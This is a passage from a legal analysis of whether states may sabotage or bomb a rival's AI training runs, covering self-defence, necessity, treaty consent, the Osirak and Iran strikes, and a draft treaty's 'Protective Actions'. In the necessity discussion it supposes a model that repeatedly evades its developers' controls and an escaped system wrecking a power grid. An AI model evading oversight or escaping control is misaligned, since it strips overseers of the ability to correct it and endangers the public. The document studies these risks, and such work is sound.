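Evidence of a plan to attack would strengthen State A's claim of self-defence. Suppose State A intercepts orders for State B's armed forces to use the model against State A's early-warning radars as soon as the run finishes on day 29. If a strike were the only way to protect the radars, day 28 might be State A's last window to prevent the attack, and most of the Tallinn experts could accept a strike then. State A would still have to use the least force that would work. If it could pause the chips remotely, it would struggle to show that a missile strike was necessary.

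Self-defence fits less well if State A fears that State B will lose control of the model. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a cyber operation could be an armed attack even if its author did not intend the harm. State A might therefore have a claim to self-defence if an escaped system wrecked its power grid and the system's conduct was attributable to State B. But before anything has gone wrong, State A cannot point to a decision to attack, because State B has not made one. Necessity suits this situation better, since State B may put its neighbours in mortal danger without attacking them, as a country with a badly built dam upstream might.

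### Osirak and Syria

Strikes on nuclear programmes are the closest precedents, because the attacking state feared what a rival might later build.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that the reactor would produce material for nuclear bombs and that bombing it once it was operating would spread radioactive fallout. In Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress.

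The United States voted for the resolution. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* quotes an American explanation that military capacity alone, however great, is not "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick gave the Council a narrower reason, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. State A could try to meet Kirkpatrick's objection by negotiating first, but negotiating would not answer the broader one, because a half-trained model gives State B at most a future capacity to do harm.

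By contrast, hardly any government condemned Israel when it destroyed a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria in September 2007, and the Security Council did nothing. Syria protested about the raid but denied that it had been building a reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency later concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. In that respect it was more like the company's hidden cluster than Osirak was, since Iraq had declared its reactor to inspectors.

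That silence is poor evidence that the raid was lawful. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018, so at the time it had offered no legal justification for other governments to accept or reject.

### The strikes on Iran

On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes the next day, and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) presents the US strikes as collective self-defence of Israel, not as a response to the safeguards breach. It cites decades of attacks by Iran and its proxies, including the hundreds of missiles that Iran fired at Israel in 2024.

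A far larger war began on 28 February 2026. According to Khachatryan, the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in twelve hours and killed Iran's Supreme Leader. The US Mission to the United Nations says in its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) that the United States acted to protect its forces, its allies and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. It calls the operation the latest stage of an existing armed conflict.

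The State Department's Legal Adviser developed this theory in an opinion of 21 April 2026, which appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). The opinion says that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". It argues that the conflict had never ended, so the United States did not need to justify each new round of force. State A could use this argument only if it was already in an armed conflict with State B.

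A footnote in the opinion would help State A more. It argues that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack may come before a hostile state obtains a weapon. The main text adds that a government judging imminence should consider how destructive the weapon is, whether the other state is developing it in secret, has defied inspections or has made repeated threats, and whether there will be another chance to act. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would fit the points about secrecy and inspections. But the opinion is about a government that, on the American account, had called for another country's destruction for decades. The footnote also goes further than the Tallinn experts, because it seems to accept a record of hostility in place of a decision to attack.

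Critics reject the main theory as well. The *Just Security* article, whose author once helped to draft such letters for the US government, argues that the theory confuses the law on how states must fight with the law on when they may start. Russia had been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, but that did not make its 2022 invasion lawful. The article also disputes that diplomacy was exhausted, since Omani mediators expected talks to continue the following week. Another *Just Security* article says the American claim needs a "very loose reading" of either an ongoing attack or imminence, and a third calls the April opinion "legally unpersuasive". The strikes do have academic defenders, as the title of *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) indicates.

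The Security Council did not settle the argument. On 11 March it adopted Resolution 2817 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution demanded that Iran stop attacking seven Arab states but did not mention the strikes that began the war. Khachatryan attributes the omission to the American veto and denies that it implies approval of the strikes. If the United States or China bombed a data centre, it could likewise veto a resolution condemning the attack.

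The later part of the war is the closest parallel to enforcing an AI agreement by force. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in mid-June. After Iran attacked three tankers on 7 July, the United States resumed bombing within hours and announced that the ceasefire had ended. Khachatryan argues that breaking a ceasefire or memorandum is not in itself an armed attack, so force that punishes a completed breach is a prohibited reprisal. The same reasoning would apply to a breach of a training cap. In early December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks had stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes.

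According to *Just Security*, the United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by claiming authority from a Security Council ceasefire resolution that Iraq had materially breached. State A could make a similar claim only if the Council had already authorised force.

### What necessity requires

Under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state may plead necessity if its act is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states it affects or of the international community as a whole. The plea also fails if the state contributed to the peril, or if the obligation it broke rules it out. Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the same plea to cyber operations.

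A well-known example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters, and began to leak oil. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain stressed the extreme danger but gave no legal justification, and no government protested.

If State B never joined the AI agreement, the company's run breaks no promise to State A, but necessity could still excuse a pause. It might even excuse deleting a copy of the model in State C, which a countermeasure against State B could not justify. But State A would have to meet every condition for necessity, and the Commission says that the plea will "only rarely" be available.

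State A can easily show an essential interest if it fears mass death. The peril is much harder to prove, because the Commission requires it to be "objectively established and not merely apprehended as possible". In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. The Commission also allows some scientific uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

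A count of FLOP would not be enough to prove the danger, because on day 10 the company has used no more computation than went into some models that the public already uses safely. State A would need evidence about this model, such as leaked test results in which it repeatedly evaded its developers' controls. Even then, the company might have fixed the fault, and State A would not be the sole judge of the danger.

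*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the precautionary principle obliges states to act against severe risks to human health without waiting for conclusive evidence. That is a good reason for a government to restrict dangerous AI at home, but it does not establish that the government may break its obligations to another state on the same evidence. Article 25 sets a higher standard for the plea of necessity, which Kurosaki calls "narrow and contested".

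State A must also show that sabotage is the only way to avert the peril. The plea fails if there is any lawful alternative, even a more expensive or less convenient one, including working with other states or through international organisations. State A would have to explain why talks or a ban on chip sales could not work in time. If State B were a party that had broken the agreement, countermeasures would be a lawful alternative. Necessity therefore matters most when State B is outside the agreement or has not yet broken it.

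The harm to State B depends on the method. A ten-day pause would hardly impair an essential interest. Disabling 10,000 chips might do so if they made up most of a small country's computing power or if its hospitals depended on them.

Even if its plea of necessity succeeded, State A might have to compensate others for their material losses. Article 27 leaves that question open, but the Commission warns that without compensation a state could shift the cost of protecting itself onto an innocent state. State A would also have to release the chips once the peril had passed.

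### Can a state plead necessity if it is racing too?

The condition that State A must not have contributed to the peril is a serious problem for the leading AI powers. In the Danube case, Hungary argued that it had stopped work on the dams to prevent environmental damage. The court rejected the plea partly because Hungary had "helped, by act or omission to bring about" the situation. The Commission adds that only a substantial contribution bars the plea, not a minor or incidental one.

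Suppose there is no AI agreement, and State A's companies train three very large models for every one that State B's companies train. If each model is equally dangerous, three quarters of the danger comes from State A. State A could then reduce the danger more by stopping its own companies than by sabotaging State B's, so it would also be difficult for State A to argue that sabotage is the only way to protect itself.

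State A might answer that its laboratories are careful and State B's are reckless. This argument is reasonable if State A has evidence for it, because the peril would then come from one badly run project rather than from advanced AI in general. State A could also say that State B would have built the model anyway. Both arguments would be hard to believe if State A's leaders had promised to win the race, or if State A had sold State B the chips.

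Racing also weakens State A's claim that the peril is grave. If State A encourages its own companies to build the same kind of system, a court could reasonably ask why State A considers the system intolerably dangerous abroad.

A state that has accepted a cap and kept to it is in a much better position against a non-party that continues to race. A small country that has never had an advanced AI programme is in the best position, but it probably lacks the means to sabotage another state's programme. A major AI power that acted at its request would need its own excuse.

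### Necessity in cyberspace, and force

Several governments have published positions accepting necessity in cyberspace, including France and the Netherlands in 2019 and Germany, Japan and Norway in 2021. The Netherlands gives as examples an attack that makes almost the whole internet inaccessible and one that causes severe shocks to financial markets. Germany notes that a state can rely on necessity even if it has not established who is responsible for an attack. These positions deal mainly with stopping harmful cyber operations. A company that trains a model on its own computers is not conducting one, so State A would have to extend the examples considerably to cover this.

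Necessity is unlikely to excuse force. The Commission says that Article 25 does not cover conduct that other rules already regulate, and gives the law on the use of force as its main example. Necessity also cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, and the Commission lists the ban on aggression as one. Belgium pleaded necessity for its military intervention in the Congo in 1960, but the Security Council debated the matter without ruling on the plea.

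State A has a narrow argument for necessity, because some lawyers think that only the gravest uses of force breach a peremptory norm. The Tallinn experts did not agree on whether necessity could ever excuse a cyber operation that amounts to force. But Article 51 of the Charter already provides an exception for emergencies, and it would mean little if a state that had suffered no armed attack could use force by pleading necessity. The *Torrey Canyon* incident does not help State A either, because Britain bombed an abandoned private ship at sea, not another state's territory.

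### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how states might use sabotage without any agreement. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

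Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. Assuming that China is the saboteur and the United States leads in AI, Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that the prediction comes true and that the sabotage slows AI development by at least six months. The possible attacks range from cyber operations against training runs to missile strikes and nuclear detonations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is more sceptical, and calls it hard to imagine a state going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity".

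Without an agreement, there is no cap to breach, so State A would normally have no right to take countermeasures. The table shows what it would have to rely on instead.

| Sabotage without an agreement | Possible legal ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-day pause or corrupted data | The act breaks no rule, or necessity excuses it | Many states' views on sovereignty, and State A's own part in the race |
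| Chips permanently disabled | Necessity if this is not force, self-defence if it is | Proof of the peril, or the lack of an armed attack |
| Missile strike | Self-defence or Security Council authorisation | The lack of an armed attack, or a veto |

For all but the mildest sabotage, the proposal depends on a preventive reading of self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but that comparison doesn't supply a legal basis, because the United States justified its strikes mainly by past attacks and an existing conflict. Neither would normally exist between two rivals in AI.

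Secrecy also makes sabotage harder to justify as self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter a rival even if nobody can tell who carried it out, but a state acting in self-defence must report to the Security Council. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that a failure to report may suggest that the state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence.

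Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger. The law could also change if states openly claimed a right to sabotage such projects and other states accepted the claim, but deniable sabotage would do little to change it.

An agreement would remove some of these difficulties. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable versions of their proposal include verification and enforcement. If a treaty capped training, a state that exceeded the cap would commit the breach that countermeasures require. The treaty would also require State A to limit its own training. Delaney thinks a state that sabotaged its rival while racing ahead would probably provoke escalation, and that the rival would be more willing to negotiate if both sides slowed down.

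## Can states consent in advance to sabotage against themselves?

If State B had agreed to the sabotage beforehand, State A would not need to justify it as a countermeasure, self-defence or necessity. Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, an act does not wrong a state that has validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. States routinely rely on this rule when they let foreign airliners cross their airspace or foreign troops use their bases, both of which would be unlawful without permission.

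When joining an AI agreement, each state could give the others similar permission to stop a forbidden run on its territory. State A would then not have to be an injured state, call on State B to comply, choose a reversible measure or keep the damage in proportion to an injury, unless the agreement required these things. The International Law Commission confirms that a state may consent in advance or while the act is under way. If it consents only afterwards, it gives up its claim, but the act was still unlawful when it happened.

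### What counts as consent

The Commission requires a state to express its consent freely and clearly. Other states may not presume consent just because the state would have agreed if asked. The consent must also come from someone with authority to give it, and who has that authority depends on the rule in question. For example, only the head of an embassy can let the host country's police inside, while a foreign military base needs approval from much more senior officials. A ratified treaty avoids most disputes over whether consent is valid.

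Consent covers only the act the state agreed to. If a country lets another's commercial aircraft fly over it, that permission does not cover aircraft carrying troops. Similarly, permission to pause a training run would not cover disabling the chips. If State B had agreed only to the sabotage of runs above the cap, and the company turned out to be doing four smaller runs, State A would have acted without consent. It would then be as liable as it would be for a mistaken countermeasure.

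Breaking a condition attached to consent does not always end the consent. In the Commission's example, a visiting force that fails to pay rent for its base breaks its duty to pay but does not become an army of occupation. Likewise, State A might owe State B something for reporting a pause to the inspectors a day late, without losing its permission for the pause. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024), a restatement by a group of Western and Israeli experts, is stricter about force and leaves the consenting state to decide whether a broken condition ends its consent.

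### Treaties with their own enforcement rules

States can also use a treaty to change the rules on countermeasures without consenting to sabotage in advance. Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility lets treaty rules displace the general ones, so the parties to an AI agreement could, for example, drop the duty to offer negotiations or declare that any breach of the cap injures every party. The sabotage would still be a countermeasure, subject to every general condition the parties had not changed.

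The best-known special rules restrict self-help. If a member of the World Trade Organization fails to comply with a ruling, another member may not suspend trade concessions in response until the organization's Dispute Settlement Body authorises the suspension. The European Union's treaties have their own enforcement system and exclude countermeasures between members.

If an AI agreement lists some penalties, such as trade sanctions, but doesn't mention sabotage, State B could argue that the parties meant the list to be complete. Under the Commission's approach, one rule displaces another only if the two are actually inconsistent or there is a sign that the parties wanted one to exclude the other. Covering the same subject is not enough. In Neumeister v. Austria (1974), the European Court of Human Rights held that a specific right to compensation for unlawful detention did not displace the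 court's general power to award compensation. State A could argue likewise that a list of sanctions leaves the ordinary right to take countermeasures intact.

### Limits that the parties cannot remove

Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. Under Article 26 of the Articles on State Responsibility, no excuse, including consent, can justify an individual act that breaches a peremptory norm. State B therefore could not authorise State A to commit torture or genocide, whatever the agreement said.

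Graham's manual offers a useful test for other obligations: a state cannot validly consent to an act that it could not lawfully carry out itself on its own territory. State B may order the company to switch off its chips, so it can let State A switch them off. But State B may not knowingly shut down systems that keep hospital patients alive, so its consent would not entitle State A to do that either.

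Article 53 is a serious risk for drafters of an AI agreement because the Vienna Convention does not allow a court to remove a clause that conflicts with a peremptory norm and keep the rest of the treaty. If a clause permitting force conflicted with such a norm, State B could argue that the whole treaty was void, including the cap. A court would probably try to avoid that result by reading the clause narrowly. The Commission expects interpretation to resolve most apparent conflicts with peremptory norms.

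Article 103 of the UN Charter has a milder effect. If a state's obligations under another treaty conflict with its Charter obligations, the Charter prevails, but the other treaty remains valid. Charter obligations include the duty to carry out binding Security Council decisions. If the Council ordered every state to leave State B's data centres alone, State A could not rely on permission in the AI agreement.

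The parties also cannot waive the rights of states outside the agreement. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not consented to it. The Commission gives the example of the customs union that Germany and Austria proposed in 1931. Under the peace treaties after the First World War, both countries owed other states a duty to preserve Austria's independence, and consenting to each other's conduct could not release them from it. Likewise, forty parties to an AI agreement could not authorise sabotage in State C, which never joined. Nor could State B permit an attack on State C's embassy in State B or on troops that State C lawfully stationed there.

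### Does consent to force expire when the state objects?

States and lawyers agree that a government may invite foreign forces onto its territory. The International Law Association's Use of Force Committee called this uncontested in a 2022 interim report, though it saw open questions about the limits of consent and its withdrawal. The hardest case for an AI agreement would arise if State B ratified a clause permitting missile strikes on forbidden data centres, then objected six years later as State A prepared to launch a strike.

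The answer depends partly on why an invitation makes force lawful. Corten, in *Intervention by Invitation*, sets out the argument that Article 2(4) of the Charter bans only force by one state *against* another, so force that a state has agreed to falls outside the ban. The alternative is that all foreign force is prohibited and consent excuses it. But if the ban is peremptory, Article 26 of the Articles on State Responsibility would rule out that excuse. Even troops invited by a government under attack from rebels would then be there unlawfully, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts.

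The Commission's commentary on Article 26 fits Corten's argument better. It says that "in applying some peremptory norms the consent of a particular State may be relevant", and gives the example of a state consenting to a foreign military presence for a lawful purpose. It does not settle whether earlier consent is enough after the state withdraws it.

*Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention* (Hathaway, Brower and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest defence of advance consent. It argues that states should be able to sign treaties that let their neighbours intervene if a humanitarian disaster breaks out. In its view, a state that signs such a treaty is using its sovereignty to protect its population. Force under the treaty would not violate that state's sovereignty, so it would not conflict with Article 2(4) or any peremptory norm, and Article 103 would not override the treaty. The paper cites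 Ian Brownlie, Tom Farer and Peter Harrell in support.

Their opponents make two objections. Louis Henkin and Michael Reisman thought that particular treaties giving a right to intervene were or had become void because they conflicted with a peremptory norm. Yoram Dinstein and Eliav Lieblich argue that a state can withdraw its consent at any time, even if the treaty says otherwise, and that force without consent then breaches Article 2(4). Niyo (2025), in *More Stick and Less Carrot*, reports that the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, has also suggested that a state must confirm its consent at the time of the intervention. Graham's manual says only that this confirmation may be necessary.

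Hathaway and colleagues reply that nobody thinks a state could stop a military intervention authorised by the Security Council by renouncing the Charter just before it began. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Charter contains both the ban on force and the Council's power to authorise exceptions, whereas an AI agreement would be an ordinary treaty meant to create its own exception to that ban.

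A humanitarian disaster also differs in practice from a forbidden training run. Supporters of advance consent have in mind a country whose government has collapsed, or whose rightful leader has lost power to a junta, so that somebody has to decide who speaks for the state. State B would have a working government that plainly refused. A missile strike over that government's objection is hard to describe as anything other than force against the state. The better view is that State A would need fresh consent, or at least the absence of an objection, although the supporters' position is respectable enough that State A's lawyers would certainly use it.

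### Four clauses that states have agreed to

When Cyprus became independent in 1960, it signed a Treaty of Guarantee with Britain, Greece and Turkey. Article IV required the three guarantors to consult each other if anyone breached the treaty. If they could not act together, each could "take action" to restore the state of affairs the treaty had created. The article did not mention force.

In Security Council debates in 1964, which Graham cites, Turkey relied on the treaty and Cyprus replied that Turkey's reading of the clause was inconsistent with Article 2(4). In July 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Greece, Turkey invaded and again cited Article IV. On the day of the landing, the Council demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention, and in August it formally disapproved of the unilateral military action. The Council did not rule on what the clause meant.

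If Article IV allowed force at all, it did so only to restore the 1960 settlement. Turkish forces took control of more than a third of the island and stayed, which is hard to fit within that limit. State A would face the same objection if it had permission to stop one run and used it to keep State B's chips idle for years.

In 1977 the United States and Panama signed a treaty on the permanent neutrality of the Panama Canal. The US Senate approved it in 1978 only with a reservation proposed by Senator Dennis DeConcini. The reservation said that if the canal closed, either country could take the steps it thought necessary, "including the use of military force in the Republic of Panama". The Senate also declared that this gave the United States no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs.

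In December 1989 the United States invaded Panama and removed its ruler, General Manuel Noriega. It relied mainly on self-defence but also said it was protecting the canal treaties. The UN General Assembly strongly deplored the invasion by 75 votes to 20, with 40 abstentions. Henkin rejected the treaty argument and added that a treaty which did permit such an invasion would be void. The canal had not been closed when the troops went in, so the invasion is a poor test of the reservation.

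The United States has argued both sides of this question. In 1979, less than two years after the Senate approved the Panama reservation, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The United States then said that a Soviet-Afghan treaty would be void if it authorised the intervention.

Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union the right to intervene in a member state in "grave circumstances, namely: war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity". The Assembly of heads of state must approve the intervention, normally by a majority of at least two thirds. This permission is clearer than Article IV of the Cyprus treaty because it specifies which events trigger it and which body must approve.

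The Union came closest to using the clause in Burundi. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council decided to send 5,000 troops during a violent political crisis, but Burundi's government refused to accept them. The Assembly did not approve the deployment. Niyo points out that the Union held back when it had neither Burundi's consent nor UN authorisation.

The **Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS)** adopted a protocol in 1999 that goes further. Article 25 allows intervention after the overthrow, or attempted overthrow, of an elected government, and in any other situation that the Mediation and Security Council chooses. Hathaway and colleagues call this wording "dangerously broad". They also observe that as few as four states could approve an intervention, because the quorum is six of the council's nine members and decisions need two thirds of those present.

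The Gambian president, Yahya Jammeh, lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave office. In January 2017 his successor, Adama Barrow, took the oath in neighbouring Senegal and asked for help, and 7,000 ECOWAS troops crossed the border within hours. Senegal, which supplied most of them, justified the operation to the UN by citing Barrow's request. ECOWAS had a treaty clause written for almost exactly this situation, but Senegal preferred to rely on fresh consent from Barrow, who did not yet control the country.

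After soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS threatened to use force unless they restored him within a week. Niger had ratified the protocol, and Bazoum had appealed for help. Lawyers disagreed about whether the ratification and the appeal would make the use of force lawful, and ECOWAS never sent troops.

These cases give little support for using force on the basis of advance consent alone. Intervening states have tended to look for a current invitation or another justification, and when Turkey relied on a treaty, the Security Council disapproved. The organisations may also have held back for military or political reasons, so their caution does not prove that they thought the clauses were invalid.

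### Withdrawing consent

If State B's consent is part of a treaty, the ordinary rules on leaving treaties should apply. A state may normally leave only as the treaty provides, or with the agreement of all the other parties. Dinstein and Lieblich make an exception for consent to force. Under Graham's manual, a state may likewise withdraw such consent at any time without giving a reason, though foreign forces should have a reasonable time to leave.

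Hathaway and colleagues find some support for the ordinary rules in a 2005 judgment of the International Court of Justice. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had allowed Ugandan troops to operate in its territory. The court noted that this permission did not come from a treaty, and held that Congo could withdraw it without formalities. Hathaway and colleagues infer that a state that had consented by treaty would have to follow the treaty's procedure. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because the court did not have to decide how a state may withdraw consent given by treaty.

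Organisations do try to hold members to exit rules. In January 2024 the military governments of Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately. ECOWAS insisted on the year's notice that its founding treaty requires and treated them as members until January 2025.

An organisation may also refuse to recognise a withdrawal by a government it considers illegitimate. When the leaders of a 2009 coup in Honduras tried to leave the Organization of American States before it could suspend the country, the organisation replied that only a legitimate government could withdraw. Niyo would similarly limit a junta's power to revoke consent that the country gave to prevent coups. State A could not use this argument on day 10, because nobody would dispute that State B's government was legitimate.

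### Why sabotage short of force is different

Most of these difficulties disappear if State A only pauses the run. Henkin, Reisman, Dinstein and Lieblich all argue from the premise that the ban on force, or the protection it gives to sovereignty, is peremptory. A pause that does not amount to force would normally infringe only State B's control over its own territory, and states waive that control whenever they admit inspectors or investigators.

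State B might reply that the ban on intervention is peremptory too. The Commission's list of clearly accepted peremptory norms includes the right to self-determination and the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture, but not the ban on intervention. In any case, State B could hardly accuse State A of coercion for using a power that State B had freely granted and could not yet withdraw under the treaty.

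The ordinary rules on withdrawal would therefore apply. If the agreement required three months' notice, State B could object on day 10 and start withdrawing, but its consent would still be in force when the run ended 19 days later. A missile strike, however, would probably become unlawful as soon as State B objected.

Permanently disabling the chips is harder to classify because governments disagree about whether it counts as force. Some lawyers think only the gravest uses of force breach a peremptory norm. If they are right, State B could perhaps bind itself in advance to accept the loss of some chips. State A would still have to explain why Article 2(4), which also covers lesser force, did not prevail over the agreement under Article 103.

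### Consent given under pressure

A state's consent doesn't count if it was given under threat of force. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Austria had not agreed to its annexation by Germany in 1938, and that coerced consent would not have excused the annexation anyway. Governments have also invented invitations to send troops. Graham's examples include the Soviet claims that Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 had asked for the troops that invaded them.

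Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Fraud and the corruption or coercion of a negotiator can also undo a state's consent. Some governments wanted the Convention to cover economic pressure too, but the 1969 conference that adopted the text condemned it only in a separate declaration.

State A could therefore probably offer State B a choice between joining the AI agreement and losing access to advanced chips. The treaty would be valid even if State B needed the chips badly, unless cutting off the supply broke another obligation. But the treaty would be void if State A threatened to bomb State B's data centres unless State B joined.

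The distinction could matter for states that negotiate while threatening each other under something like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that signed to avoid missile strikes might later argue that it had never validly accepted the cap or the sabotage clause. Its argument would be much weaker if its rivals had threatened only to pause its training runs.

Pressure can also discredit a treaty that remains legally valid. Hathaway and colleagues give the example of the 1903 treaty that let the United States intervene in Cuba to protect "life, property and liberty". President Theodore Roosevelt used it to send troops in 1906. The United States had made Cuba accept such a right as a condition of ending its military occupation. By the middle of the twentieth century, states had largely stopped making such treaties, mainly because of accusations that they served colonial ends. Smaller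 parties to an AI agreement could make the same accusation if they had to accept sabotage on their territory while the United States and China did not.

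## What could an enforcement clause in an AI agreement lawfully authorise?

The most explicit enforcement clause in a published draft agreement appears to be Article XII of the November 2025 text by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would let parties take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, against anyone trying to build superintelligence.

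Similar agreements often leave such threats unspoken. Scher and colleagues favour writing them down because deterrence is central to their plan and they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. They also note that a written clause can specify when such actions are acceptable, which may help to prevent misuse. But in the notes to the earlier version, MIRI's authors call themselves "not well-versed in international law", and both versions include a request for expert review.

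### Who decides, and on what evidence?

Under Article XI of the draft, State A first asks State B for an explanation. If the answer does not resolve the matter, State A can go to the Executive Council, which may request documents and hold closed technical sessions. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Most of these powers should be lawful because each party consents to them when it joins. But the Executive Council's recommendation could not make military force lawful, because the power to authorise force belongs to the UN Security Council.

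State A does not have to wait for the Council, because Article XII lets any party act on "credible evidence" that a state or company is working towards superintelligence in violation of the draft's limits, or "imminently intends" to. Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines in Article XI are short enough for parties to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

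The evidence standard also affects who bears the loss from a mistake. Suppose State A has credible evidence of a forbidden run at a declared data centre in State B and pauses the chips. It then turns out that they were running an old model for customers. If the pause were a countermeasure, State A would owe reparation. Under Article XII, State A could argue that State B had consented to action on credible evidence, whether or not there was a violation. The draft does not define "credible" or require compensation for mistakes. A duty to compensate would be fairer and would give State A a reason to check its evidence.

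Protective Actions "should" be a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", a party should first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Visa bans are normally retorsion, and the parties can agree to allow the economic measures among themselves. However, the last-resort rule may rarely apply, because a training run that takes 29 days is nearly always time-sensitive.

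The acting state must also publish a statement in which it explains the purpose of the action, identifies the target, says what would end the action and promises to stop at that point. The parties can bind themselves to this procedural duty whatever the legal basis of the action. The duty is hard to reconcile with secretly corrupting training data, although the state may delay the statement until "security permits". The statement need not include any evidence, and it would not replace the report that a state acting in self-defence must make to the Security Council.

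### Consent or self-defence?

Article XII cites the right of self-defence, says that this right may require pre-emptive action, and then "authorizes" Protective Actions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is ambiguous in the same way. It describes the article in one place as acknowledging a right that states have, and in another as authorising them to act.

If the article only acknowledges self-defence, State A can still pause a run only in response to an armed attack. If it records State B's consent, State A doesn't need to show an armed attack. State B would favour the first reading, since consent must be clear. The second is more convincing, because the article lists the permitted acts and expressly covers action against parties. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding a sentence in which each party consents to specified acts on its own territory.

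The table gives the best legal ground for each kind of action.

| Protective Action | Against a party | Against a state outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Remote pause, or loss of the run | Consent, which should hold | No consent, so State A needs necessity or an argument that the act breaks no rule |
| Seizure of chips | Consent, but doubtful if troops must force their way in | Self-defence, which normally fails |
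| Permanent disabling of chips | Consent if this is not force, which governments dispute | Necessity if this is not force, otherwise self-defence |
| Military strike | Self-defence, because consent to force probably lapses when the state objects | Self-defence, which fails without an armed attack |

Seizure is easier to justify at sea. A party could agree in advance to let others board its ships and remove undeclared chips. Liberia and Panama have similar agreements with the United States for cargoes linked to weapons of mass destruction. A party's consent would not cover the ships of states outside the AI agreement.

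The parties cannot widen their right of self-defence by declaring, as Article XII does, that superintelligence anywhere would threaten them all, because forty states cannot change the Charter for the rest of the UN. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, has since proposed seeing the agreement as a "defensive military coalition". That description may help explain the agreement to governments, but an alliance's right of collective self-defence also depends on an armed attack against one of its members.

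The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. None of these three cases tested whether a state can consent to such action by treaty. The United States and Britain defended Desert Fox by relying on earlier Security Council resolutions. Scher and colleagues offer precedents only as evidence that a measure is feasible, not that it would work.

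### When the violator sits on the council

The two versions differ most in who judges violations. In the earlier one, MIRI proposes a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members. No member has a veto and most decisions need only a majority, so if all fifteen voted, eight could find the United States or China in violation.

The November 2025 council initially consists only of the United States and China, and can take positive decisions only by consensus. Scher and colleagues say this membership reflects which countries matter most in AI and allows faster responses because fewer states have to approve changes. They leave room for more members.

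Either country could therefore block a finding against itself. MIRI suggests that the Council might serve as a "neutral arbitrator", but it could hardly be neutral in a dispute between its only two members. Barring the accused country from voting would not help, because the accusing country would then decide alone.

A veto would also affect the review that follows each Protective Action. The Council can act against a party if it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, but a two-member Council could not make that finding against one of its own members. The member could probably also prolong its action, because an action can end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, and each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

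The violator's veto would not stop State A from acting, because Article XII does not require a Council finding. In a dispute between the two leading AI powers, the parties would therefore probably skip the draft's procedures and act unilaterally. The earlier council avoids this problem, but the United States and China may refuse to join a body that can outvote them. As a compromise, a panel from uninvolved countries could establish the facts, and its finding could stand unless both Council members rejected it.

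### The promise not to retaliate

Under Article XII, the parties also promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or respond to them with reprisals or sanctions. They agree that an action meeting the article's requirements is neither aggression nor a justification for force.

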